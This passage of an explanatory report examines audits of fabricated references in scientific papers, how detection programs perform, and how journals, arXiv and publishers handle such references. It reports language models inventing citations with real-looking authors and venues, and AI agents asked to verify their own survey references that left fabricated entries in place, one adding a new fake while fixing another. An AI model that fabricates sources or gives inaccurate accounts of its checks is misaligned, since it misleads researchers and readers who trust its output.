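| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | Papers with an untraceable or badly wrong reference | 2020–2024 and 2025 | 0.89% and 1.61% |
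| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | NeurIPS | Papers with a fabricated reference | 2025 | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | Papers with at least two fabricated references or badly wrong author lists | 2025 | About 5% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four other computer science conferences | Papers with an untraceable or reworded reference | 2025 | 2–6% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE Technical Symposium | Papers with a fabricated reference | 2026 | 2.3% |

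### When the rise began

Researchers were using language models to polish their writing by early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, but fabricated references became common later. In the Cornell team's data, the steepest rise begins in mid-2024, and Xu and colleagues found no clear change until 2025.

Sakai and colleagues found fabricated references in 0.12%, 0.26% and 0.37% of papers at the three computational linguistics conferences held in 2024, in date order. The rate rose to 1.81% at the next conference, in spring 2025, then to 1.91% that summer and 3.70% in November. Authors submit their papers months before a conference, so many of the fabricated references in the spring 2025 papers probably date from the second half of 2024.

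Publication delays explain some of the lag in journals, where a paper can take a year or more to appear, but not on arXiv, where papers usually appear within days. The Cornell team suggests the cause was the arrival of AI search and research assistants that produce citations automatically. Xu and colleagues similarly point to AI agents that can write whole sections of a paper with little supervision.

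Neither team tested this explanation, and it doesn't fit easily with the controlled tests, in which tools that searched generally fabricated fewer references than models without search. Still, if the new tools led authors to take many more references from models, or to check them less, fabricated references could have become more common even as the tools improved. Authors may also have kept using chatbots without search and relied on them more. The audits don't show which tool produced a reference, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

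It is also unclear how fast the problem is growing. Topaz and colleagues found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers over seven weeks in early 2026, up 11% from the previous quarter. That is a much slower rise than before, but seven weeks is too short to establish a trend. None of these audits covers papers published after 1 April 2026, so they can't show the effect of newer models or the checks publishers have since introduced.

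### Few fabricated references per paper

Fabricated references seem to be spread across many papers with a few each, rather than concentrated in a small number of worthless papers that a language model wrote from start to finish. The Cornell team sorted papers by how many of their references were unmatched. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the rises were 1.4 and 0.02 points. SSRN had more papers with at least half unmatched, and its rises were 7.4 and 2.0 points.

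The other audits also found that most affected papers have only one or two invalid references. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, about 89% of the affected papers had just one, though many of these references were probably ordinary mistakes. The 4,046 fabricated references in biomedicine average 1.4 per affected paper.

Most affected papers have only one or two fabricated references, but some have many more. Topaz described a paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fake, in a statement quoted by HealthDay. When İlter audited 50 survey papers on AI, just two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabricated references. In a small sample, a few such papers can therefore account for a large share of the fabricated references.

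### Differences by field and journal

The Cornell team found the highest rates in the social sciences and computer science. The social science figure comes from SSRN, which has recently taken in many papers from other fields, partly through arrangements with journals such as *The Lancet*. The rise remained when the team excluded those papers.

The team ranked the journals in PubMed Central by how often their papers become highly cited, and divided them into ten groups. The top group had markedly lower rates of fabricated references than the rest, and the bottom group had markedly higher ones. In the eight groups between them, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend, so a journal's standing is a poor guide to the risk unless it is near the top or bottom.

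### Signs of AI writing

If language models are causing the rise, fabricated references should be more common where authors use the models more. To test this, the Cornell team ran 127,182 arXiv abstracts through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Subfields with more AI-assisted writing tended to have higher rates of fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.44 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A different method of estimating AI use gave 0.36. The same relationship appeared among individual papers.

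A correlation of 0.44 means that differences in AI writing statistically account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. A weak link is to be expected, because an abstract can show whether the author used AI to write it, but not whether the references came from a model. Careless authors may also be more likely both to use AI and to make other mistakes. The correlation alone is therefore only moderate evidence, but the timing of the rise and the controlled tests, in which models produced this kind of reference, point to the same cause.

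### Newer authors and smaller teams

Fabricated references are also more common in papers by less experienced authors. The Cornell team compared papers that had unmatched references with papers from the same month and field that had none, and adjusted for ordinary matching failures. They looked mainly at the last author, who in many fields is the senior researcher. In papers with fabricated references, the last author had published fewer papers before 2023, with a difference of 62% for arXiv papers, 63% for bioRxiv, 73% for SSRN and 27% for PubMed Central.

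Papers by one author or a small team also had much higher rates of fabricated references than those by large teams. The audit doesn't show why. A newcomer is less likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist, and someone working alone has no co-author who might notice. Large teams may also rely less on models to find references.

By 2025, authors who cited fabricated references were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Their output relative to that group had grown 1.9-fold on arXiv and 3.1-fold on SSRN. The Cornell team links this growth to evidence that language models help less experienced researchers write more papers, and warns that the people most likely to cite nonexistent work now publish at a high rate.

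At least part of the growth has a simpler explanation. People just starting their careers in 2022 had few earlier papers, so their output would have grown quickly even without AI. The gap also narrows less when the team looks at each paper's most productive author instead of its last author, with growth of 1.5-fold on arXiv and 2.2-fold on SSRN. The evidence that newer authors cite more nonexistent papers is much stronger than the evidence that AI has made them unusually productive.

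## Why the audits disagree, and how the rates compare with older errors

In January 2026 İlter posted a preprint reporting that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work. In November İlter replaced it with a corrected version, which puts the rate of fabricated references in the same 50 papers at 0.14%. Nearly all of the original 17% came from faults in the audit's software.

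A reader, Rafał Wrona, asked how the 17% related to the preprint's breakdown of the reference errors, so İlter went back to the papers. The first program had read them as PDFs, and extracting text from a PDF often drops spaces or runs separate lines together. The new audit used the source files used to make the PDFs, where each reference is usually a separate entry.

The first program had extracted 5,514 references and classed 939 of them as "phantoms". İlter traced these to the source files:

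- 652 were real works, which the new program verified automatically.
- 42 were real works with a faulty identifier, web pages and similar sources, or references that the program couldn't check.
- 37 needed a check by hand, and none was fabricated.
- 208 matched no reference at all. They were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines.

İlter lists four mistakes in the first version:

1. The rule for recognising DOIs accepted too much text. If the space after a DOI had disappeared, the program took the next words as part of the DOI, failed to find the result, and recorded an invented identifier.
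2. The program extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, which contain a third of all the references.
3. Some of the statistics for individual papers don't follow from the stored data, in which the 16 unread papers have a phantom rate of zero.
4. The preprint described a stable rate over 16 months, but the papers covered only four and a half.

Only the DOI mistake turned real references into phantoms, and it explains just 116 of the 939. There was already good reason to doubt the 17%, because the first version had classed 737 as parsing failures, meaning that the program couldn't make sense of the extracted text.

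Nine of the 13 fabricated references are in papers that the program did not read, and it missed the other four in a paper that it did read. The first audit therefore missed all 13, and none of the 939 references it flagged was fabricated.

İlter's 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate, 0.08% to 0.25%, is also too narrow, because the calculation treats each reference as independent and 11 of the 13 come from two papers. Another 50 surveys could easily include several papers like these or none at all.

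### Why chimeric references pass automated checks

İlter's second program was much better, but it still couldn't find most of the fabricated references without help. It scored how closely each title resembled the nearest title in the databases. A score of 85% or more counted as a match, 50% to 85% as a partial match, and anything lower as not found.

Before the review by hand, the program listed 49 references as possible fabrications because it couldn't find the title or the identifier belonged to another work. Only five of the 49 were fabricated. The other eight fabricated references were among 277 partial matches, most of which were real works. A program that accepted all partial matches would have missed those eight, and one that flagged them all would also have flagged hundreds of real references.

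One chimeric reference is hard to detect because parts of it are real. It cites a paper on a language-processing method called REPE, by Zhang, Chen and Zhao, at the 2024 EMNLP conference. The method and the conference both exist, and the DOI starts the way that conference's DOIs do. But Zhu and five colleagues introduced REPE at a different conference, in a paper whose main title is "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners". Comparing authors would expose the reference, but only if the program first found the right paper under its very different title.

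### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate program gives mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 references are fabricated, and that a program catches all three but also wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It flags 13 references, and 10 of them are real. In general,

share of flags that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

- p is the share of references that are fabricated.
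- d is the share of fabricated references that the program catches.
- f is the share of real references that it wrongly flags.

With a fabrication rate (p) of 0.3%, a detection rate (d) of 100% and a false-positive rate (f) of 1%, only 23% of the flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.3%, the same as the fabrication rate.

In checks by hand, *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 30 of 464 candidates, and Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabricated reference in one in ten of the papers their program had flagged.

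False flags affect a larger share of papers than of references. If a program wrongly flags 1% of real references, an honest paper with 50 references has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of at least one flag. A conference that rejected papers based only on these flags would reject many honest ones.

### How detection programs perform in tests

Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, tested their program Hallucinator on 50 NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had already found fabricated references. Hallucinator flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and a manual check confirmed 107. Of the 65 false alarms, 32 came from misreading the PDF, for instance by taking a journal's name as part of the title. Another 23 came from differences in author lists, such as a report listed under a company's name instead of its authors' names. The last 10 were real works missing from the databases.

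That makes 62% of the flags correct, but about 4% of the references in these papers were fabricated, far more than usual. Hallucinator wrongly flagged 2.6% of the real references. If it had the same error rates on papers where only 3 in 1,000 references were fabricated, about 10% of its flags would be correct.

Hallucinator also found 36 fabricated references in these papers beyond the 100 on GPTZero's list. If GPTZero missed that many in papers it had already singled out, it probably missed some affected papers entirely. Russinovich and colleagues may have found so many more affected NeurIPS papers partly for this reason and partly because they used a different definition.

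The same program did much worse in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, where Badalova and Mayr tested five programs on 71 real references and 33 problematic ones. Hallucinator wrongly flagged 28 of the real references (39%), and RefChecker wrongly flagged 36. The test was small, 26 of the 33 problematic references were in a single document, and "problematic" included faults such as a wrong DOI.

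RefChecker is the program behind the audit by Russinovich and colleagues, who usually found fabrication rates below 1% of references. It can't have flagged half of the real references there, so its settings, or what counts as a flag, must make a large difference. (Badalova and Mayr's own reference list credits Hallucinator to "Bianchini, G.", though the address it gives is for Stringhini and Blackburn's program.)

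In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a larger test of 2,526 references, 1,036 of them real, and asked twelve language models to judge them without searching. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of the real references but caught fewer than half of the false ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the false references but flagged 70% of the real ones. For most models, the hardest errors to catch were real papers listed with another paper's authors, and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two.

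When Kim and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a lookup tool, its false-alarm rate (the share of real references it flagged as fabricated) rose from 13% to 43%. Models with such tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing, although every database lacks many real papers. Most models also had higher false-alarm rates for papers published after their training. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real references from 2021–2023 and 76% of those from 2024–2025.

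Kim and colleagues got the best results when their own program checked each entry first and passed only the doubtful ones to a language model. The combination caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. They regard this result as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the test.

The last column of this table applies the formula above to each result, again assuming that 3 in 1,000 references are fabricated.

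| Program or model | Test | False or faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinator | Stringhini and Blackburn | 96% of those on GPTZero's list not yet corrected | 2.6% | 10% |
| Hallucinator | *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* | 88% | 39% | 0.7% |
| RefChecker | Same | 97% | 51% | 0.6% |
| CheckIfExist | Same | 94% | 48% | 0.6% |
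| HalluCiteChecker | Same | 55% | 28% | 0.6% |
| HalRef | Same | 73% | 75% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kim and colleagues | 48% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same | 92% | 16% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Same | 91% | 70% | 0.4% |
| Two-step system | Same | 99% | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Kim and colleagues' own estimates are more favourable because they assume that 2% of references are fabricated, a rate they call realistic for a conference. But 2% is closer to the share of *papers* with a fabricated reference. The share of references that are fabricated is usually well under 1%.

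Other published accuracy figures need similar care. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a program caught 94 of 100 fabricated references, but the test included no real ones, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100. *CiteAudit* reports that its own tool scored highest on its own test. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* gives the tool's accuracy as 97.2% and reports that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged nearly half of the genuine references. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a program detects rare errors, because if 3 in 1,000 references are fabricated, a program that never flags anything is 99.7% accurate.

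False alarms also affect the controlled tests of language models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* used another language model with web search to recheck 75 references that its program had classed as hallucinated, and found that eight were real. This suggests that the paper's fabrication rates are slightly too high, although the paper treats it as a sign that they are conservative.

### The gap between the two PubMed Central audits

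The audits disagree most about PubMed Central. The Cornell team's *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that 0.27% of references there were fabricated in August 2025. Papers in its sample average 51 references, so that rate implies nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of that year and 57 in early 2026. The Cornell estimate for 2025 is about 27 times as high as theirs.

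Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PMID. (Badalova and Mayr say "a DOI or PubMed ID", but the audit mentions only the PMID.) Ordinary publishing software is unlikely to give an invented paper a PMID. Inera's *PubMed Reference Checking & Correction*, for example, describes a program that looks up references in PubMed and leaves a comment for the editor when it finds no match. The fabricated references in the audit presumably had another paper's PMID, supplied by a language model or a careless match.

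This restriction could explain the whole gap if about 96% of fabricated references had no PMID. Roughly 1.1% of the references that Topaz and colleagues left out would then be fabricated, which is plausible. But 96% may be too high. In Linardon and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, most fabricated references had an unrelated article's DOI. If publishers' systems turn some of those DOIs into PMIDs, more than 4% of fabricated references would have one.

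The audit's filters probably removed many fabricated references too, because they had to be strict to avoid false alarms. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), a Chinese interview with Topaz, reports that false alarms were the team's hardest technical problem. Wrongly flagging just 0.01% of the 97.1 million references would produce 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the 4,046 references the team counted as fabricated. To reach its precision of 91%, the program could wrongly flag only about one real reference in 270,000.

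Topaz calls the count a lower bound, according to The Slop's *97 million citations scanned fake references surged 12 fold*. The article also says that reviewers confirmed the program's findings in "roughly seven out of ten cases". This apparently confuses the program's precision with the reviewers' agreement with one another, which had a kappa of 0.71. The audit had described this kappa as agreement in about seven of ten cases, which isn't what kappa measures.

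The Cornell team's figure could be too high. Its program compares titles, so if language models increasingly reword the titles of real papers, the excess unmatched rate rises even though the papers exist. Topaz and colleagues tried to remove such cases. But the Cornell team's manual check broadly agreed with its estimate, so rewording could raise the figure somewhat but cannot explain a 27-fold gap. Even if half of the excess were real papers, a 13-fold gap would remain.

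The figure of 1,400 means about 14 extra unmatched references per 100 papers, which is harder to reconcile with another of the Cornell team's results. The share of PubMed Central papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by only 1.4 percentage points. Both can be true if many of the extra references are in papers that already had an unmatched one, or if each affected paper has many. The second explanation doesn't fit the other audits, which mostly found one or two per paper.

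The *Nature* sample described by Naddaf and Quill gives a rough third estimate. About 160 of every 10,000 publications in it had at least one invalid reference. If each of those had 1.4 on average, as in the audit by Topaz and colleagues, there would be about 230 invalid references per 10,000 publications. The sample covered all subjects, and its count was probably too low. The rate for biomedicine is therefore likely to be several times what Topaz and colleagues found, but it could be well below 1,400. Checking a random sample of references without a PMID by hand would settle much of the question.

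### Language models, paper mills and indexing

Topaz and colleagues suggest that language models, paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) and changes in journal indexing may all have contributed to the rise in fabricated references.

Topaz became interested in the subject because of a false reference from a chatbot. 林 reports that Topaz had used the chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references before submitting it. The journal's editor then questioned one of them, which the chatbot had added and which cited a paper that didn't exist.

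The argument from timing holds only if authors took about a year after ChatGPT's release to start relying on models for references. CIDRAP quotes Topaz and colleagues as reasoning that language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and that papers take 100–200 days to go from submission to publication, so AI-assisted papers would appear from mid-2024. But 200 days after ChatGPT's release is June 2023, a year earlier. It is quite possible that authors took that long to adopt models, which would also explain the late rise on arXiv.

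The false entries themselves are better evidence. In the surveys that İlter audited, the same two invented co-authors appear in different references. The references for two real AI systems list generic pairs of authors, such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa", and another reference names its author as "The AI Guy". Someone who misremembers a paper is unlikely to make mistakes like these. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example of a reference with a real title and the correct venue, but the listed authors are prominent computing education researchers who didn't write the paper and published nothing together that year.

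Language models readily make this kind of mistake. When Stringhini and Blackburn asked ChatGPT 5.2 for well-known papers on fuzzing, a method of testing software, it gave one real title with the right surname for the first author but mostly wrong names for the others. They also had two AI agents write surveys. Codex 5.3 fabricated 6 of its 50 references and Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated 3 of 53. After they were told to check and correct their references, Opus still had one fabricated reference and Codex still had six, because it had fixed one and added another.

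Paper mills account for some of the fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues found 11 papers from 2025 with the same two core co-authors, all in one surgical journal. The papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics, nanovaccines and gut bacteria. That pattern suggests a mill, but 15 is a tiny part of the 4,046 fabricated references, and it isn't clear how many of the rest came from mills. Mills can also use language models, so the two explanations can overlap.

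Changes in indexing could affect the PubMed Central figures, for example if the archive took in more journals with poor checks. They can't explain why fabricated references also increased on arXiv and at computer science conferences. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may innocently copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. Copying helps to spread fabricated references, but it doesn't explain how they originated.

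Language models are therefore very probably the main cause of the rise. The evidence doesn't show what share of the fabricated references they produced, and it rarely proves that a particular author used a language model.

### Fabricated references beside the older errors

Before AI, about 80 in every 1,000 quotations in medical papers seriously misrepresented their source or had no support in it. In August 2025, the Cornell team's estimates for fabricated references were between 2 and 4 per 1,000 in three of its four collections and 19 per 1,000 in the fourth, SSRN.

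| Error | Where | Unit | Number per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bibliographic error, before AI | Medical journals, median survey | References | 380 |
| Any quotation error, almost all before AI | Medical journals | Quotations | 169 |
| Major quotation error, almost all before AI | Medical journals | Quotations | 80 |
| Fabricated, August 2025 | SSRN | References | 19.1 |
| Fabricated, August 2025 | arXiv | References | 3.9 |
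| Fabricated, August 2025 | PubMed Central, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | References | 2.7 |
| Fabricated, August 2025 | bioRxiv | References | 2.1 |
| Fabricated, late 2025 | PubMed Central, Topaz and colleagues | References with a PMID | 0.13 |

The fairest comparison is with PubMed Central, because the older studies also covered medicine. Major quotation errors were about 30 times as common as fabricated references are now, using the Cornell team's estimate, or about 600 times as common, using the count from Topaz and colleagues.

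The fabrication rate is per reference and the error rate is per quotation, but major quotation errors are far more common in either unit. A paper cites each reference about 1.56 times on average. If papers cite fabricated references as often as other references, 2.7 per 1,000 references is also 2.7 per 1,000 quotations, and the ratio is still 30. Per 1,000 references, there were about 125 major quotation errors (80 × 1.56), about 46 times the number of fabricated references. Some references are misquoted more than once, so the ratio of misquoted references to fabricated ones is a little lower.

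Differences between fields matter more. For SSRN the same calculation gives a ratio of only about four, but it compares papers in social science, law and the humanities with a rate from medicine. The older rate in those fields may be higher, since the check of leading history journals found no support for 24% of citations. SSRN's fabrication rate is also unusually uncertain because it comes from a small part of the data.

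Topaz and colleagues instead compare fabricated references with an overall error rate of about one in four references in medical articles. Baethge and Jergas had also made an estimate of about that size, but have since recalculated it as 17% of quotations. Both figures include minor errors. A fabricated reference provides no evidence at all, so it is fairer to compare it with major errors only.

However, fabricated references are increasing, while the rate of quotation errors has shown no clear trend in four decades. In PubMed Central, the fabrication rate would have to double about five times to match the older rate of major errors. Fabricated references add to the older errors, because authors can still misread real papers.

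Language models may also be changing the number of quotation errors. A model can suggest a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it, and none of these audits would detect the error. Stringhini and Blackburn call such references "more insidious" than fabricated ones and believe that AI has made them more common, but they haven't measured this. The medical estimate can't show such a change either, because it only covers articles up to 2022.

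## What happens to a fabricated reference after submission

Audits of published papers count only the fabricated references that got past everyone who handled the manuscript. Some editors now reject many submissions for containing fabricated references. But when a journal accepts a paper with one, the reference usually stays in, and publishers have corrected very few of these papers after publication. Other authors may then cite the nonexistent work. In the best-documented case, a researcher found 137 papers citing an education article that nobody wrote.

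### Screening by journals and conferences

Alison Johnston, a political scientist who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses iThenticate, a plagiarism-detection program, to compare each manuscript's references with published reference lists. A reference to a real paper often closely matches entries in other lists, so she looks for odd or partial matches and checks those by hand. Authors she catches cannot resubmit the work to the journal.

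A quarter is far more than the 1.6% of publications in which *Nature*'s journalists found an invalid reference. But one month at one journal is weak evidence, and political economy belongs to the social sciences, where fabricated references seem to be especially common. Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, reports that its software flags possible reference problems in around 5% of manuscripts. These include citations of retracted or irrelevant work, and some flagged references turn out to be fine.

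Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, says its software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which he takes as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion of them. His company sells the software, and the submissions came from publishers that had chosen to try it, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere, but it does fit Johnston's experience.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences, screened its 2026 submissions on a much bigger scale. GPTZero's program checked more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 of them, or 1.3%, for human review. Some of the flagged references had titles that matched no known publication, some had broken DOIs, and some named authors with no connection to the work. The conference's programme chairs told Naddaf and Quill that around 1,000 manuscripts contained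 flagged references. They rejected every paper with a confirmed fabricated reference but wouldn't say how many they rejected.

Those figures average nine flags per affected manuscript, whereas most affected papers in the audits of published work had one or two false references. Papers with many fabricated references may be more common among submissions, because editors and reviewers can also reject them for other faults. But a program that misreads the format of one reference list can flag many real entries, so the average alone doesn't show that such papers were common.

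Publishers respond differently when they find a fabricated reference in a submission. Springer Nature says it withdraws the manuscript. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject it, or ask for a revision if the errors neither affect the conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct. Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor issues. A revision removes the false entry but may not improve the evidence, because the author can delete the reference and leave the unsupported sentence, or substitute a real paper that doesn't support the sentence either.

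Many journals have no check that would catch fabricated references. Tay notes that the automated tools some journals use typically test only the formatting and whether the DOI works. A well-formatted reference with no DOI would pass. CIDRAP reports that Topaz and colleagues want publishers to verify references automatically before peer review, when a journal can still return a manuscript without issuing a public correction.

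### What gets past arXiv's moderators

arXiv doesn't conduct peer review. Its moderators decide whether a submission is suitable, often after noticing something suspicious in the title or abstract, and nobody systematically checks the reference list. Automated tools also flag some submissions for features such as an unusual bibliography or formatting that resembles bullet points, and a moderator then takes a closer look.

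*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a paper by a Cornell team, used 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. It estimated that by the end of that period, 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. It also estimated that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv passed moderation and appeared on the site.

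Moderation therefore stopped about 21% of them. To see whether that is good or bad, it helps to know how many would have disappeared if arXiv had rejected the same number of references at random. Let r be the share of all submitted references that were in rejected papers. If both of the team's estimates apply to the same period, then

0.212 = 4.5r / (4.5r + 1 − r)

This gives an r of about 0.056, so random rejection would have stopped 5.6% of the fabricated references. The moderators stopped nearly four times as many, mostly without looking for them. Most fabricated references still got through because arXiv rejects only a small share of submissions and many of the affected papers otherwise look ordinary.

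The estimates are less exact than the decimals suggest. According to the supplement to *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the team used different programs to extract references from rejected and accepted papers. In a test on 2,201 papers, the references extracted from plain text and from source files overlapped by about 85%. The rejected papers also go back only to January 2022, which leaves less than a year before ChatGPT to establish how many of their references would normally go unmatched. If the 2.2% rate in rejected papers is 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers, the accepted rate should be about 0.49%, but the team's main estimate for arXiv that month was 0.39%.

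arXiv's rejection doesn't stop authors from posting the same paper on another server or sending it to a journal. The 21% is therefore the share that moderation kept off arXiv, and some of those references have probably appeared elsewhere.

### From preprint to journal

The Cornell team checked whether fabricated references in preprints from bioRxiv, the biology preprint server, remained after publication. It started with 9,245 preprints that had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, journals or conferences had published 3,992 of them, and 2,241 of those were available in PubMed Central under a suitable licence. The team searched these published versions for the same reference titles and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

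This is a statistical estimate, because the team didn't know which unmatched references were fabricated. If fabricated references disappeared between preprint and publication more often than other unmatched ones, the share of unmatched references that disappeared should have grown as fabrication became more common. The team used this pattern to estimate how often fabricated references survived.

The 85.3% covers only papers that a journal published. More than half of the 9,245 preprints had not appeared in a journal or conference by the end of 2025. Some were too recent to have been published, and journals had presumably rejected others. If an editor rejects a paper because of a fabricated reference and no other journal publishes it, the estimate doesn't count that success.

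This could explain how Shockman's figures and the Cornell team's can both be right. Journals may stop many fabricated references by rejecting whole manuscripts, as Johnston does, but rarely notice them in the manuscripts they accept.

Reviewers did not necessarily catch the 14.7% of fabricated references that disappeared before publication, because authors often revise their reference lists, dropping some works and adding others. If 95% of genuine references survive this process, an 85.3% survival rate would mean that about one in ten fabricated references disappeared for some reason beyond ordinary revision (1 − 0.853/0.95). If only 85% of genuine references survive, ordinary revision would explain the whole loss, and the review process would have made no difference.

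The two survival rates also cannot be multiplied to estimate that 67% of fabricated references get from submission into a journal. arXiv mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, whereas the 85.3% comes from biology. Many papers go to a journal without appearing on a preprint server first.

Fabricated references also get through review at selective conferences. Sakai and colleagues report that more than 100 of the affected papers at the EMNLP conference in 2025 were in its main programme or in *Findings*, its companion volume. Reviewers had recommended these papers over many others. The missed references are weak evidence of how well they judged the research, but most reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey said they didn't check references thoroughly.

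### Corrections and retractions

The audit by Topaz's team flagged 2,810 biomedical papers. Topaz told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that 98.4% of them "remain in the literature without correction", which means publishers had corrected or retracted only about 45.

Publishers may have left the rest uncorrected because they didn't know about most of the references until the audit, and because investigations take time. By the audit's estimate, about 9% of the references it classed as fabricated were probably real, so some of the papers need no correction. But the earliest papers it covered, from January 2023, had been online for more than three years when the audit came out in May 2026.

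When a publisher acts, it has to decide whether to replace the reference or retract the paper. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, told Naddaf and Quill that the company corrects a paper if the authors can document what went wrong, such as a translation tool altering the references, and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. More often, Graf said, fabricated references are a sign of broader problems with the content.

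In January 2026, Cabanac reported on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers, that the dental paper had cited his preprint as a *Nature* article. The journal corrected the error in March. Duane, one of the paper's authors, said the team had used ChatGPT to help find relevant references and had "independently reviewed and verified" them all. He said the corrupted entry got in by accident during drafting and did not affect the paper's conclusions.

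The journal could correct this entry because it corresponded to a real preprint. But the preprint didn't seem to support the sentence that cited it. If that sentence is still in the paper, the correction has made the reference look right even though it still doesn't seem to support the claim.

Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article that falsely cited six scholars, then wrote to each of them. One of the six, Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard University, received an apology and news of the retraction on 31 March. She praised the editor's care and said she suspected that most such references are never discovered.

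Cabanac learned of his case from an automatic Google Scholar alert, and Richardson from a conscientious editor. Both routes work only if the reference names a real person. If a model invents the authors too, nobody receives an alert and the editor has no one to contact.

Journal editors sometimes make the same mistake. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an opinion piece about academic freedom that the two coeditors and deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published in their own journal. At least nine of its 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, began an investigation.

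Volunteers find many of the other cases. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist, uses a few scripts to take references from Crossref and look for DOIs that don't work or that lead to a different paper. By April 2026, he had checked more than 500 affected papers by hand and reported them on PubPeer, according to Naddaf and Quill. Some of these presumably have ordinary bibliographic errors, but the total is about ten times the number of papers that publishers had corrected from the biomedical audit.

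### Records without documents

After publication, Google Scholar can also create a citation-only entry for the reference, even though it has never found the work. To measure how often this happens, the Cornell team took references that matched nothing in its other databases and for which Google Scholar had no paper. It then counted those whose titles still appeared in Google Scholar, either as a citation-only entry or in another paper's text. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of the team's collections.

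The rise is not good evidence that authors are citing one another's fabricated references. The team counted a title even if it appeared only once, and warns in its supplement that Google Scholar may have picked up a fabricated title only from the paper that first cited it. The number of these entries would rise if language models produced more fabricated references, even if nobody repeated one.

The team's main estimates can't show how often authors repeat fabricated references either. The team's program counts a reference as matched if the work has a citation-only entry with at least three citations, so the estimates leave out the most widely repeated fabrications.

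A citation-only entry can mislead even careful people. As Information Matters explains, someone who searches for a nonexistent article may find the papers that cite it and take them as confirmation that it exists. An author can also export the entry to a reference manager, where it looks much like any other saved reference.

Tay describes how false records can also appear outside Google Scholar. Many journal and e-book platforms automatically add a link beside each reference that lets readers look for the work through their own library. Clicking the link for a fabricated reference can bring up what looks like a library catalogue record, with an option to request a copy from another library. Few readers would know that the software has only filled in a form with the details from the reference.

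### The article that Williamson and Piattoeva never wrote

"Education Governance and Datafication" is the best-documented fabricated reference that many papers cite. It lists Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, and Nelli Piattoeva as its authors. The two have written together on similar subjects, including a 2020 book chapter, but they didn't write this article. In late 2025, Tay reported that its citation-only entry in Google Scholar had 43 citations.

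Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* summarises a post in which Williamson traced some of the citing papers. He told *The Observer*, a British newspaper, that the article had taken on a "life of its own", according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026).

Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* describes the main conclusions of a later, more detailed study of the case. The study used Google and Google Scholar to find 137 papers that its author could read. The false references in them combined real authors, journals, dates and keywords in recurring patterns. Nearly 30% were duplicates, and the others varied. The study also searched outside Google Scholar and included variations, so the 137 papers don't mean that citations had tripled since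 Tay's count.

Some of the citing papers give publication dates in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay suggests that people may have created the reference themselves, perhaps by confusing two real works, and that language models only helped spread it later. This is possible, since the authors it names published real work on the subject at about the same time. But Tay also notes that the citing papers come from very poor sources whose dates may be wrong. DOI registration dates or the earliest archived copies of the papers' web pages would be much better evidence than the year printed on a paper.

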